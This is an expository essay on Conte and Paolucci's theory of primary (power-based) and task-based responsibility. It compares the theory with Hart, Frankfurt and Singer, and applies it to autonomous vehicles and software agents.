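# Primary and Task-Based Responsibility in Autonomous Agents

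## What are the two kinds of responsibility, and where does the distinction come from?

An agent has primary responsibility for a harm that it has the power to prevent or reduce. It has task-based responsibility for a task that it has accepted, through a role or a promise, and that someone else is counting on it to do. Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci drew this distinction in *Responsibility for Societies of Agents* (2004) for all kinds of agents, including people, institutions and computer programs.

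A mother about to go out asks which of her children, John or Mary, will take out the dog today. Both offer. She entrusts the task to John because Mary is much better at answering the telephone politely. John forgets, and the dog urinates on the mother's new Chinese carpet.

John took on a task and his mother relied on him to do it, so he owes her an answer for the stain. Mary did not fail at a task, because nobody gave her one. But she had offered to take the dog out, and presumably she could still have done so when John did not, so she had the power to prevent the stain. Conte and Paolucci hold that assigning the task to John lowers Mary's responsibility for the carpet, but they do not claim that it removes it. Any responsibility she still has is what they call primary responsibility, which comes from her power over the outcome.

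### Agents, roles and commitments

The example involves only a family, but the vocabulary comes from research on multi-agent systems, which are collections of agents, often programs, that act in a shared environment and affect what the others can achieve. An organisation is a multi-agent system with a settled division of labour. It consists of roles, which are positions that carry tasks, obligations and often powers. A physician's role, for instance, includes caring for her patients' health. A commitment is narrower than a role. It is one agent's promise to another to carry out a particular task, like John's promise about the dog. Roles and commitments both create obligations, which are requirements on an agent to do something, but obligations also come from laws and general norms that nobody agreed to.

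In Conte and Paolucci's account, only deliberative agents can bear responsibility, meaning agents that can foresee consequences, reason about them and choose. This capacity comes in degrees, so a child, who has less of it than an adult, is correspondingly less responsible. They expect that people will be able to attribute responsibility to automated systems that work among other agents. But they also suggest that an artificial agent might be to its designer or user roughly what a child is to a parent, with only the human accountable for what it does. They don't work through an example of either case.

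Both definitions concern social harm, which is a state of the world that reduces an agent's or group's power to reach its goals. The victim need not know about the harm; for example, gossip can ruin a man's reputation before he hears it. An agent can bear primary responsibility for a harm that it did not cause, intend or notice.

This is why Conte and Paolucci call responsibility an objective property. An outside observer can assess it, and the agent cannot give it up at will. Task-based responsibility is also objective, but the agent must first know of the role and be willing to take it. Once John has said yes, he remains responsible for the dog even if he changes his mind.

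They go further and describe task-based responsibility as a "conceptual evolution" of primary responsibility, and say that nobody can understand task-based responsibility without primary responsibility. This is a strong claim, because it implies that an account of what John owes his mother depends on an account of what John, or Mary, had the power to prevent. They don't derive the claim when they introduce it, so its support has to come from the detailed definitions.

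### Causation, obligation, guilt and accountability

In ordinary speech, "responsible" is easily confused with "caused it", "had to do it", "is guilty" and "must pay for it". Much of the 2004 article is an attempt to distinguish these ideas.

Causing damage is different from being responsible for it. A small child may cause damage without being responsible, because the child had no power to avoid it. The child's parents may be responsible for the damage although they neither caused it nor decided on it.

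Obligation is harder to separate from responsibility. Task-based responsibility includes an obligation, since John ought to take out the dog, but primary responsibility requires none beforehand. Conte and Paolucci describe a woman who discovers that her best friend's husband is having an affair. Nobody requires her to tell her friend, but if she keeps silent, her friend may still hold her responsible later for a humiliation that a warning would have prevented. The obligation in such cases comes after the harm, because an agent that is responsible for a harm ought to answer for it. This separation may not hold completely, because Conte and Paolucci also write in a note that social groups demand that responsible agents use their power against potential harms, and a standing demand of that kind looks much like an obligation.

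Guilt implies responsibility, but not the reverse. A bystander who could have stopped an assault and did nothing is responsible to some degree for the victim's injuries, but the attacker is guilty because he caused them and could have refrained. Conte and Paolucci define guilt as being the responsible cause of a harm, but they also write that guilt, unlike responsibility, implies some decision. These two accounts can conflict. John forgot, so he decided nothing, but if leaving a dog indoors counts as causing the stain, he is still guilty under the definition.

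Accountability follows from responsibility and means having to answer for a harm by giving reasons, repairing it or bearing a penalty. Suppose a woman lends her car to a friend who has no driving licence, and the friend kills a pedestrian. The lender is responsible because she had the power to keep the keys, and she is held accountable when a court makes her bear costs. An agent can also be responsible without being accountable. On this view, if it used its power against the harm but that power was insufficient, nobody can blame it or call it to answer.

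The separation matters to Conte and Paolucci because rival definitions don't preserve it. They reject the legal philosopher John Gardner's 2003 definition of responsibility as the ability to justify one's choices. They object that it reduces responsibility to accountability and is still a theory about decisions, when Mary may not have made any decision about the dog.

### Looking forward and looking back

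Responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking, a distinction that cuts across the one between power and task. Backward-looking (or retrospective) responsibility concerns what has already happened, and forward-looking (or prospective) responsibility concerns what an agent has still to do or prevent. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, illustrates the first with a judge who wants to find out who committed a murder, and the second with a student who has an essay to write before the due date. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Responsibility* gives an example in which two people divide forward-looking responsibility, the doctor for prescribing the right drugs and the patient for taking them correctly.

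Task-based and primary responsibility can each apply before or after a harm occurs. Roles supply the most familiar forward-looking cases, and people most often ask who could have prevented something once it has gone wrong, but Conte and Paolucci's definition of primary responsibility covers both potential and actual harm. While the dog is still waiting by the door, John has a task to do and Mary could prevent a harm. Once the carpet is wet, the mother can ask John why he did not do his job and Mary why she did not step in.

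The difference in time also partly explains why people confuse responsibility with obligation. When people speak of a government's moral responsibility to help another country, they usually mean that it ought to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* sets that usage aside and discusses whether a person stands in the right relation to her actions for others to hold her accountable for them. Task-based responsibility covers both usages, because it starts as something the agent ought to do and, if the agent fails, becomes something the agent must answer for.

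### From the duties of office to the 2004 article

The two ideas are far older than their names. Conte and Paolucci trace the general one to Aristotle, for whom the bearers of responsibility are decision-makers who can foresee the consequences of acting or not acting and choose accordingly. They keep the capacity Aristotle describes but do not require an actual decision, so an agent can be responsible for harm it could have prevented even if it never decided whether to prevent it. They trace responsibility by role to Plato's *Republic*, with its ranks and their separate functions, and to Cicero's *De officiis*, a treatise on duties whose title word, *officium*, they translate as duty or responsibility. That translation needs care because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word "responsibility" became established in modern European languages only towards the end of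 the eighteenth century, in debates about representative government. Cicero wrote about what a person owes because of their position. Later readers classed this as one kind of responsibility, alongside a more general kind.

The best-known modern classification is that of the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in an essay of 1967 called "Varieties of Responsibility". Hart told the story of a drunken sea captain so as to use the word in each of its senses. Karin Boxer goes through them in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*:

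- *Role-responsibility*: as captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew.
- *Causal responsibility*: he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he himself maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Storms can bear this kind as well as people can.
- *Capacity-responsibility*: there were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions.
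- *Liability-responsibility*: the courts found him responsible for negligence and for the loss of life and property, and he is also morally responsible for the deaths.

Task-based responsibility is closely related to Hart's role-responsibility, which he tied to a distinctive place or office in a social organisation with duties attached. He used "role" loosely enough to cover two friends on a mountaineering expedition who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, so the example of John and the dog would seem to fit. But Hart doubted that every duty is a responsibility. A soldier whose officer orders him to pick up a single piece of trash has a duty, but Hart thought we would not normally call it one of his responsibilities. His best guess was that the word applies to fairly complex duties that need care or attention over a long period. Conte and Paolucci set no such threshold,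 and a single walk with the dog is enough for them. Boxer agrees with Hart about usage but doubts that calling all duties responsibilities would do much harm. The looser usage is more convenient for a theory meant to cover small jobs that one agent hands to another.

Primary responsibility has no exact counterpart on Hart's list. Causal responsibility is too narrow, since Mary did not cause the stain. Capacity-responsibility describes the agent's mind but not its power over a particular event, and liability-responsibility is closer to what Conte and Paolucci call accountability. The closest match is in Boxer's criticism of Hart. She argues that "role" should include the position of moral agent, which every normal adult occupies and which makes each of us responsible for our own actions and character. Boxer starts from roles and treats general responsibility as a very wide role, whereas Conte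 and Paolucci start from general responsibility and treat roles as a development of it. Her general responsibility is also narrower than theirs, because it covers only what an agent does itself, while theirs includes harms that other agents cause.

Other authors have included both ideas without deriving either from the other. Hans Lenk, in *What is Responsibility?* (2006), lists four dimensions of responsibility: responsibility for actions and their results, "task and role responsibility", universal moral responsibility, and legal responsibility. He describes universal moral responsibility as independent of roles and impossible to delegate, and observes that people sometimes use their restricted role responsibilities to avoid it.

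Conte and Paolucci also call primary responsibility "de facto". They credit Hart and his co-author Tony Honoré with the contrast between de facto responsibility, which is inherent to human beings, and de jure responsibility, which legal terms or contracts define. They cite the 1985 edition of *Causation in the Law* without a page number. That book is mainly about causation, and argues that courts rely on common-sense notions of it when they determine legal responsibility. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on selections from the book discuss a contrast between moral and legal responsibility but do not use the terms de facto and de jure. The two labels are therefore safest treated as Conte and Paolucci's report of the book, unconfirmed by a passage from it. Their reference list does not include Hart's 1967 essay, where the likeness to task-based responsibility is clearest.

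In a case from the same teaching notes, the law may make parents pay for harm their young children caused, even when the parents could not have prevented it, simply because someone needs compensation. If people can be legally responsible for harm they had no power to prevent, then at least some responsibility assigned by rules does not derive from primary responsibility.

The distinction first appeared under these two names a year before the article, in *Social Responsibility for E-Governance*, which Conte and Paolucci (2003) presented on 23 June at a workshop on regulated agent-based social systems. Its abstract includes both kinds in almost the same words as the later version. By e-governance, Conte and Paolucci meant indirect ways of regulating the people and firms that use information technology, without necessarily issuing rules. They thought a theory of who is responsible for what would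 help by showing whom to call to account, including when programs negotiate or trade on someone's behalf.

The 2004 abstract added one word, "pre-formal", to describe the model. The article's definitions use letters for agents, tasks and states of the world, but they don't belong to a logic in which a reader could prove anything. Conte and Paolucci ran no experiment and built no system. Their evidence consists of cases like the dog and the carpet, and the reader's agreement about them. Their own answer to whether Mary is responsible to her mother is "probably not". They planned to formalise the concepts later in a logic of possible worlds. They expected to need a numerical measure as well, because such a logic can express that Mary is responsible but not that she is less responsible than she would have been if her mother had never asked John.

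## When does power over an outcome make an agent responsible for it?

Conte and Paolucci build their definition of primary responsibility in stages. In the first stage, an agent x is responsible for a state of the world s when x can prevent s. The state may be in the future or may already have occurred.

An agent is responsible for an outcome only if it could have prevented it, and being able to repair the damage afterwards is not enough. Someone who can clean a carpet but could not have kept it dry is not responsible for the stain. Conte and Paolucci base the condition on prevention because people often have to answer for events they let happen.

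So far s could be any state. For social responsibility, they add that s must be a social harm, a state that reduces some agent's or group's power to reach its goals. The victim may be a person, an institution or a public good, and the loss may be of life, health, liberty, reputation or resources. Suffering alone is not enough. If a woman's success makes her rival miserable with envy, that is not a social harm, because the rival has lost no power to reach her goals.

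The article suggests two ways to make this precise. One is to count the possible futures in which the victim reaches its goals and see whether s leaves fewer of them. The other is to give each possible future a value for the victim and see whether s lowers that value. Either measure would also count some losses that nobody calls harms. For example, if two people apply for one job, the one who gets it reduces the other's power to reach a goal. A note in the article adds a condition that could exclude this case. It says that a harm is socially relevant when the group has an interest in avoiding it, and most groups have no interest in avoiding fair competition.

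With these additions, x has primary responsibility for s when s is a social harm and x can prevent or reduce it.

### Preventing and bringing about

Conte and Paolucci distinguish two powers an agent may have over someone else's goals. Suppose agent y cannot reach its goal q if p is true. Another agent has negative power if it can bring about p, and aversive power if it can prevent p. Only aversive power makes an agent responsible. A toddler who can knock over a lamp has negative power, but may not be able to foresee the fall and avoid it. The toddler's father has aversive power if he is close enough to move the lamp.

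A simple logic in which every proposition is either true or false cannot distinguish the power to prevent an outcome from the power to bring one about. In such a logic, preventing p is the same as bringing about not-p. For example, a museum guard who prevents damage to a painting brings it about that the painting is undamaged. Because the two powers have the same logical form, the logic cannot explain why only one of them should matter for responsibility.

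Adding time distinguishes preventing an outcome from bringing one about. Conte and Paolucci suggest reading "prevent p" as "p is never true", and "bring about p" as "p is true, and x's action made it true", where x is the agent. A visitor needs only a moment to damage the painting, but the guard has to keep it safe all afternoon. This reading of "prevent" is incomplete because it does not mention x. A painting that nobody tries to touch also stays undamaged all afternoon, even without a guard. A full definition would have to say that x can guarantee this result, whatever the visitors try.

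### Testing for power

To find out who had aversive power over a particular harm, an observer looks for sources of power outside and inside the agent. Conte and Paolucci list four external sources:

- *Empowerment*: an institution may have given the agent authority over the situation. If a visitor spoils a painting, the guard is more responsible than anyone else who saw it happen. (Powers of this kind usually come with a role, so they also bear on task-based responsibility.)
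- *Standing*: a newcomer's warning may deter people less than the same warning from a well-known member of the group.
- *Control of resources*: if someone is shot, the gun's owner is more responsible than other people, all else being equal. The more harm a resource can do, the more aversive power its owner has, because the owner can keep it from misuse.
- *Position*: some agents are better placed than others to see a harm coming. Conte and Paolucci cite work by Kaminka and Tambe on teams in which one member can see a partner's mistake before the partner does.

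Internal power comes from physical capacities, such as strength and health, and from the mental capacity to predict events, reason about them and decide. An agent needs both internal and external power. A strong swimmer on the far side of a lake has the internal power to save a drowning child, but not the external.

Suppose a man lends his car to a friend, who then has an accident. He clearly controlled a resource, the car, since he could have kept the keys. No institution had put him in charge of road safety, and his standing matters only if his friend would have listened to a warning from him. His position matters more, because he was well placed to foresee an accident if he knew that she had recently had a nervous breakdown or that the old car needed careful handling. To prevent it, he needed the mental ability to connect what he knew with what might happen, and physically he only had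 to keep the keys.

Conte and Paolucci conclude that the lender is responsible if he could have foreseen the accident. If he could not, and the driver is herself a deliberative agent, he is not responsible. This also explains the earlier case of the friend without a driving licence, because the missing licence is a warning the lender could have heeded.

An agent can be responsible for a harm it did not foresee, but only if it could have foreseen it. The lender is responsible if he knew about the breakdown and never gave it a thought, but not if his friend had carefully hidden it from him.

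### Extenuating factors

After finding an agent with aversive power, the observer asks what lowers that agent's responsibility. Conte and Paolucci ask whether circumstances made it hard for the agent to act or to foresee the harm, whether another deliberative agent directly caused the harm, and whether the first agent could have predicted that. They also ask whether anyone coerced the agent and whether a norm required the harmful outcome.

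They present these factors as lowering the degree of responsibility, but in their examples the factors often remove it altogether. The lender who could not foresee the accident is not responsible, and neither is a bank cashier forced at gunpoint to give a burglar the combination of the safe. Obstacles, coercion and unforeseeable events have this effect because they take away power. An agent with no power would already have failed the earlier tests, so the two steps are one assessment of how much the agent could have done in the circumstances.

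A norm can relieve an agent of responsibility for an outcome without removing its power over that outcome. Conte and Paolucci imagine a woman who witnesses a murder and testifies, after which the court sentences the murderer to death. She could have prevented the execution by keeping silent, and she may well have foreseen it, but they say she is certainly not responsible. Similarly, a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life is "not quite" responsible for the pain that follows, while a surgeon who refuses out of mercy is responsible for what then happens to the patient. Obeying a norm is no excuse if a higher norm forbids the act. A Nazi officer who followed orders is still responsible for his victims, unless he was under a real threat to his own life, because the law of nations ranks above military duty.

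A ranking of this kind also settles the case of a woman who knows that her best friend's husband is having an affair. Keeping silent exposes her friend to humiliation, but speaking may end a long and happy marriage. According to Conte and Paolucci, she is accountable for the humiliation only if her social group considers it worse than the end of the marriage.

Conte and Paolucci try to fit norms into a theory of power by treating the ability to resolve conflicts between norms as another power that responsible agents have. This doesn't quite succeed, because the witness has the same power over the murderer's life whether or not her society approves of the death penalty, but her responsibility for his death may depend on whether it does. Primary responsibility therefore depends on both power and a social ranking of harms and duties. An outside observer can still assess it, but observers from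 different societies could judge the same act differently. Conte and Paolucci accept that the content of responsibility varies through history.

### Answering for the harm

An agent cannot renounce primary responsibility, because disclaiming it does not change what the agent is able to do. A lender who announces that he takes no responsibility for his car can still refuse to lend it. If he sells the car, he loses both the power and the responsibility. Conte and Paolucci say that agents can give up only the privileges that bring responsibilities, not the responsibilities themselves. They think this makes responsibility a better deterrent, since nobody can escape it by refusing it in advance.

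Conte and Paolucci excuse an agent that used its power but failed to prevent the harm. Suppose a neighbour turns a garden hose on a burning house, and the house burns down anyway. The definition makes her responsible to some degree because she could reduce the damage, but she is not to blame for the loss of the house because she lacked the means to save it. People may still have to ask her what she did before they can excuse her. Since Conte and Paolucci count giving reasons as part of accountability, it would be more accurate to say that she may have to explain what she did but does not have to repair the damage.

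In their account, the victim, or an institution that supports the victim, first asks the agent for its reasons. If these neither justify nor excuse what happened, the agent must repair the harm or pay compensation, and it may also be punished or lose privileges such as a driving licence or a bank account. The burden on each agent increases with its degree of responsibility and decreases as more agents share it.

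Conte and Paolucci give no formula. The simplest rule that meets both conditions divides the total cost in proportion to degrees of responsibility:

cost to one agent = total cost × (that agent's degree ÷ the sum of all the agents' degrees)

Suppose the car accident causes €9,000 of damage, and the driver is twice as responsible as the lender. The driver pays €6,000 and the lender pays €3,000. If a passenger turns out to be as responsible as the lender, the driver pays €4,500 and the other two pay €2,250 each.

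But if the driver disappears and the others have to cover her share, the rule makes the lender and the passenger pay €4,500 each, although they are no more responsible than before. The rule also conflicts with one of Conte and Paolucci's own examples, in which a man who witnessed a rape and did nothing might have to answer for his passivity but will not bear the consequences of the rape itself. A threshold would fit their examples better. Agents with little responsibility would owe an explanation, and only those with more would owe repair.

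### Can a program be responsible?

If an agent cannot deliberate, someone else may have to answer for it. Conte and Paolucci call this vicarious responsibility. An agent x has it for another agent y when y is entrusted to x, people credit x but not y with the power to stop y from harming itself or others, and x is accountable for harm that y suffers or causes. Parents usually have this responsibility for a young child, and they also have to look after the child's interests. Conte and Paolucci suggest that a designer or user might have it for an artificial agent. That responsibility would be more limited, because the human would have no duty to look after the program.

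Later in the article, however, Conte and Paolucci expect automated systems themselves to serve as "artificial loci of accountability". The two passages conflict if they concern the same program, but they are compatible if designers answer for programs that cannot foresee and prevent harm, and more capable programs answer for themselves. The comparison with children supports this reading, because children become more responsible as they mature. But Conte and Paolucci do not distinguish these two kinds of program themselves, or say how much foresight a program would need to be accountable.

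In *Responsibility of AI Systems*, Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) borrow three conditions for responsibility from the philosophers Braham and van Hees. The agent must act autonomously and intentionally and be able to tell right from wrong; its action must be causally related to the outcome; and it must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Their example is an autonomous vehicle, by which they mean the software that controls a car. If the brakes are broken and the car cannot steer clear, holding the software responsible for a collision would be unjustified. In Conte and Paolucci's terms, the software has lost its external power.

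In the main example, a blue and a red self-driving vehicle approach an intersection where a pedestrian, Alice, is in the way. A building hides her from the blue vehicle, but the red one can detect her. If the blue vehicle turns and hits her, its lack of information may excuse it. Dastani and Yazdanpanah add that the excuse may fail if the blue vehicle could have got the information, for instance from the red vehicle or from cameras on the building.

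Conte and Paolucci's definition also applies to the red vehicle, even if it never touches Alice. It could have foreseen the collision, and if it could have sent a warning in time, it had aversive power. The red vehicle's responsibility is harder to establish under Braham and van Hees's causal condition, because one would have to show that failing to send a message was a cause of the collision.

Dastani and Yazdanpanah also ask whether a vehicle has an excuse if its manufacturer designed it to protect passengers above everyone else, and so it never considers running off the road. Conte and Paolucci would presumably say no, because they hold agents responsible for their own peculiar preferences when these affect others. But the manufacturer also has primary responsibility for the result, because it chose this preference and could have chosen another.

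Treating programs as responsible could have the unwelcome side effect of making it easier for their owners to avoid responsibility, especially as the programs become more capable. A person who puts a program to work is in much the same position as the man who lends his car. If the program is a deliberative agent and its user could not have predicted what it would do, the user is not responsible. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* describes such agents as operating, to some degree, independently of the people who design and deploy them. That independence makes a program more useful, but it also makes its mistakes harder to predict.

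The foresight test provides part of the answer. A designer may be able to predict that a program will make mistakes without being able to predict a particular one, just as someone who lends a car to an unlicensed driver can foresee an accident without knowing where it will happen. Conte and Paolucci also allow several agents to be responsible together, so a program's responsibility need not replace its designer's.

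It is less clear what it would mean for a program to answer for a harm. The program could give reasons by producing a record of the information it had, the options it evaluated and how it ranked them. Dastani and Yazdanpanah suggest that people could explain a system's behaviour in terms of its knowledge, sensor data, preferences and norms. Repair is easy when it only requires reversing a payment or resending an order, but compensation has to come from someone with money, such as the owner or an insurer.

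An administrator can take away a program's privileges by withdrawing its passwords, lowering its spending limit or barring it from a market. Conte and Paolucci mention reputation systems, which were already in use in online commerce, and expect potential partners to avoid a program with a bad record. This would protect others even if the program took no account of its reputation. It would deter harm only if the program, or a person who controls it, tried to keep a good record and could not start again under a new name.

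### Does this make everyone responsible?

A person with ten euros to spare can reduce hunger somewhere in the world. Hunger is a social harm, and she can foresee that it will continue. It seems to follow that she and nearly everyone else are responsible for it.

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer defended a similar principle, that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. If I walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond, I should wade in, even though my clothes will get muddy. Singer's conclusion is stronger than Conte and Paolucci's, because he says what people ought to do, while they say only who is responsible. But his principle applies to fewer cases, because it limits how much a person must sacrifice to help, and their definition has no such limit. It counts a man as responsible even if he could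 save the child only by giving up his own life, because he has the power to prevent the death. The social ranking of harms may still keep others from holding him accountable.

In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), David Miller discussed the capacity principle, which assigns responsibility for putting a bad situation right according to how able each agent is to do so. If a swimmer is in trouble off a crowded beach, the strongest swimmer present should attempt the rescue. The principle selects someone to act, whereas Conte and Paolucci's definition applies to everyone on the beach who could help. Miller did not think capacity alone was enough, partly because it ignores how the situation arose. Conte and Paolucci can reply that they deal with this under guilt, which belongs to the agent that caused the harm.

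Conte and Paolucci's best answer to the objection from hunger is that responsibility comes in degrees and does not require a prior obligation. The woman with ten euros has very little power over hunger compared with a minister who controls the grain stores. This answer is plausible, but it relies on the measure of degrees that they left for later. Their theory was supposed to show whom to call to account, and it cannot do that if all it establishes is that everyone is responsible to some degree. In practice, rough comparisons are often enough to show, for example, that the museum guard is more responsible than a visitor. But they do not settle who owes what in cases such as world hunger, where millions of people each have a little power.

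### Could the agent have done otherwise?

Some philosophers deny that responsibility requires the power to avoid what happened. The usual version of this requirement is that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that this principle is false.

In Harry Frankfurt's best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and waits to see what Jones will decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will force him, perhaps with a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

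Frankfurt first considers cases of coercion. A man has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear, he is not responsible for the action. But if he acts on his original decision and the threat plays no part, he is responsible, even though he would have given in to the threat. On this view, people are excused because the coercion led them to act, not because they had no alternative.

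This creates a problem for Conte and Paolucci's bank cashier example. Suppose the cashier is secretly working with the burglars and plans to give them the combination anyway. A burglar who does not know about the arrangement points a gun at him. Like an honest cashier, he could not have resisted. If the gun removes his power to protect the safe, it also removes his responsibility, even though he handed over the combination for his own reasons.

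Conte and Paolucci's definition, however, is about harms rather than actions, which gives it some protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) discusses a separate principle for consequences, on which people are responsible only for results of their actions that they could have prevented. John Martin Fischer, in *Reply to van Inwagen*, calls a closely related claim by Peter van Inwagen the "principle of possible prevention". Suppose Black wants Jones to vote for the Republican candidate. Jones may be responsible for voting as he did, but the candidate would have received the extra vote whatever Jones was inclined to do, so Jones is plausibly not responsible for the candidate having one more vote.

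The principle is less plausible when the consequence is a death. In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) describe a man called Sam who calmly plans to murder a mayor. His friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that will make him carry out the murder if he wavers. Sam kills the mayor without wavering, so the device does nothing. They argue that Sam is responsible for the particular shooting, which has its own causal history, and even for the general fact that the mayor is shot, which would have been true either way.

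Conte and Paolucci define a social harm as a state of this general kind, because the mayor loses his life whichever way it happens. Sam could not have prevented that loss, so under their definition he is not responsible for it. They also hold that nobody can be guilty without being responsible, so he is not guilty of it either. This is hard to accept, because Sam killed on purpose and for his own reasons.

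A defender of the definition could say that Sam still had the general ability to refrain, since nothing was wrong with his mind or body. Some philosophers defend the original principle this way. But Conte and Paolucci require external as well as internal power, and Jack's device removes the external power. Another defence attacks the example, in which the device needs an early sign of what Sam will do. If that sign already determines his decision, it is doubtful that he is responsible, and if it does not, he could still have decided otherwise. Frankfurt's supporters have answered with cases that need no such sign, but critics dispute those too. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Kadri Vihvelin (2000) argues that stories like Frankfurt's give no good reason to abandon the ordinary view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

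Replacing power with causation would not be enough. Fischer and Ravizza imagine that Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington, and that Joan can deflect it to a less populated part of the city but cannot keep it from hitting the city. If she deflects it, she is responsible for which part it hits, but not for its hitting Washington. They use the case against Robert Heinaman's view that people are responsible for states of affairs that their intentional actions help to explain. Conte and Paolucci's definition gives the right result here, because Joan can only reduce the harm, and if she deflects the missile she has used all the power she had.

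The definition is also more plausible for failures to act, such as Mary's failure to take the dog out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob sees someone robbing and beating a man outside his house and decides not to bother calling the police. Unknown to him, every phone in the city is out of order. Bob does not seem responsible for failing to call the police, because he could not have done so, although he may be responsible for failing to try. Even this is disputable, because the same entry describes a lazy lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown, and who would have been paralysed by fear if he had even considered a rescue. He seems responsible even though he could not have helped.

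The power to prevent a harm is therefore a better test of responsibility for harms that an agent allows than for harms that it deliberately causes. Conte and Paolucci could add a clause for agents like Sam, who cause an inevitable harm for their own reasons, but their definition would then include causation, which they designed it to do without.

### Real and believed ability

An agent may be wrong about what it can prevent. Conte and Paolucci mention this possibility but don't pursue it, saying that their definitions apply equally to real and believed ability. But the two can lead to opposite conclusions about who is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fred, who feels that he can resist a cigarette but cannot, and his sister Fanny, who feels too weak to resist but could with a little effort. Suppose each of them smokes in a room with someone who has asthma. Only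 Fanny is responsible for the resulting attack if real ability counts, and only Fred is if believed ability counts.

The rest of their theory favours basing responsibility on real ability rather than believed ability. They say that agents cannot give up responsibility at will, but if believed ability were the test, an agent could escape responsibility by convincing itself that it was helpless. Real ability alone would be too harsh a test, because someone standing next to an unmarked switch may be physically able to stop a dangerous machine without having any way of knowing it.

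Conte and Paolucci's requirement that an agent be able to foresee the harm suggests a compromise, which is to require also that the agent be able to discover how to prevent it. Similarly, Dastani and Yazdanpanah excuse the blue vehicle for missing information only if it had no opportunity to get that information. Under that requirement, Fanny is responsible because she could have discovered her ability by trying, but the person next to the switch is not responsible unless a manual was within reach.

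## What must an agent know and accept before a role makes it responsible?

In another of Conte and Paolucci's examples, John has an urgent fax that he cannot send himself, and his colleague Mary says she will take care of it. (These two are adults, not the John and Mary of the dog story.) Others in the office could also have sent the fax, but Mary knew about it and agreed to send it. If it never arrives, John therefore has a complaint against her that he does not have against them.

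Conte and Paolucci describe task-based responsibility as a relation that links an agent x (Mary) to a task t (sending the fax), to the agent z who entrusted her with it (John), and to the harm z would suffer if x did t badly, partly or not at all. The task is part of z's plan for reaching a goal. If the fax is a bid for a contract, John's goal is to win it, and his plan also includes writing the bid and meeting the client.

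The entrusting agent need not be the one who benefits. If a father hires a tutor for his daughter, the tutor answers to him for a missed lesson, even though the loss is mostly the daughter's. The task can also be ongoing. Someone in charge of a piece of equipment, for example, has to keep checking that it works.

### Roles and promises

An agent can take on a task by accepting a role or by committing itself to that task alone. A nurse who accepts a post on a ward becomes responsible for giving each patient each dose without agreeing to each one separately. The role can also include tasks that nobody mentioned when she took the post. Mary has no such role in the office, so the fax is her job only because she promised to do it.

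In Conte and Paolucci's account, a commitment needs agreement on both sides. In the earlier example, Mary offered to take the dog out, but her mother chose John, so no commitment linked Mary to her mother. With a role, the agent agrees earlier and in less detail, and the entrusting agent can be hard to identify. Conte and Paolucci write that parents are entrusted with raising their children to maturity, but they don't say whether the child, the other parent or society entrusts them.

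### Relying on someone and counting upon them

Once Mary has agreed, John stops thinking about the fax. Conte and Paolucci call this counting upon her, and they distinguish it from merely relying on her. They take the idea of reliance from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who analyse delegation by listing what each agent believes and wants.

Falcone and Castelfranchi explain in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) that the simplest case is weak delegation, in which an agent builds into its own plan something that another agent is going to do anyway. For example, a shopkeeper's neighbour salts the pavement on icy mornings. The shopkeeper wants the pavement clear, believes he can and will clear it in time, and would rather he did it than do it herself. These attitudes make up her trust in him. She then decides to rely on him, so her plan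 for the morning includes his salting the pavement and she aims not to do it herself. The neighbour may not know that she is relying on him.

In strict delegation the two agents have an agreement. The delegated agent knows that the other is relying on it and accepts the task.

Reliance, as Conte and Paolucci use the term, falls between weak and strict delegation. The entrusting agent believes that x knows about the reliance, but x need not have agreed to anything. The table compares weak delegation, reliance and counting upon.

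| Attitude of z, the agent that depends on x | Weak delegation | Reliance | Counting upon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants x to do the task | yes | yes | yes |
| Believes x can do it | yes | yes | yes |
| Believes x will do it | yes | not required | yes |
| Believes x knows that z depends on it | not required | yes | yes |
| Makes no other arrangement | will not do it itself | will not ask anyone else | stops concerning itself with the task |
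| Believes x has an obligation to do it | not required | not required | yes |
| Expects no further cost | not required | not required | yes |

The shopkeeper already expects that x will do the task, although Conte and Paolucci introduce this expectation as something that counting upon adds to reliance. John has beliefs that she lacks, mainly about obligation and effort. He thinks that Mary ought to send the fax, not just that she probably will. He also expects to put no more effort into it than it took to get her to agree.

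### What a disappointed agent loses

If Mary forgets the fax, John may suffer three losses. His delegation costs are the wasted effort of finding someone and explaining the job. His opportunity costs come from the solutions he gave up, such as asking a colleague who was free at noon but has since gone home. His investment costs include the goal itself, which is the contract, and any goals that depended on it, perhaps including hiring an assistant with the money.

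The shopkeeper can suffer nearly the same losses. If her neighbour oversleeps, it may be too late to salt the pavement before the shop opens, and she may lose a morning's trade. She avoids only the delegation costs, because she never asked him to do it. For the same reason, he does not have to answer to her for the task. The losses help to measure what a disappointed agent can claim, but whether it has a claim at all depends on x's obligation and how x came to have it.

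### The definition and its gap

Conte and Paolucci's formal definition does not repeat their requirement that the agent know of the role and be willing to take it. It makes x responsible before z for a task t when two conditions hold:

- x has an obligation to do t, because of its role in z's plan or because it made a specific commitment to z.
- z counts upon x to do t. This means that z believes x has the obligation, wants x to fulfil it, believes x will do so, believes x believes that z is counting upon it, and believes t will get done at no further cost to z.

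All the beliefs and wishes in this definition are z's. It requires z to think that x knows about the task, but x doesn't have to know about it or have agreed to it.

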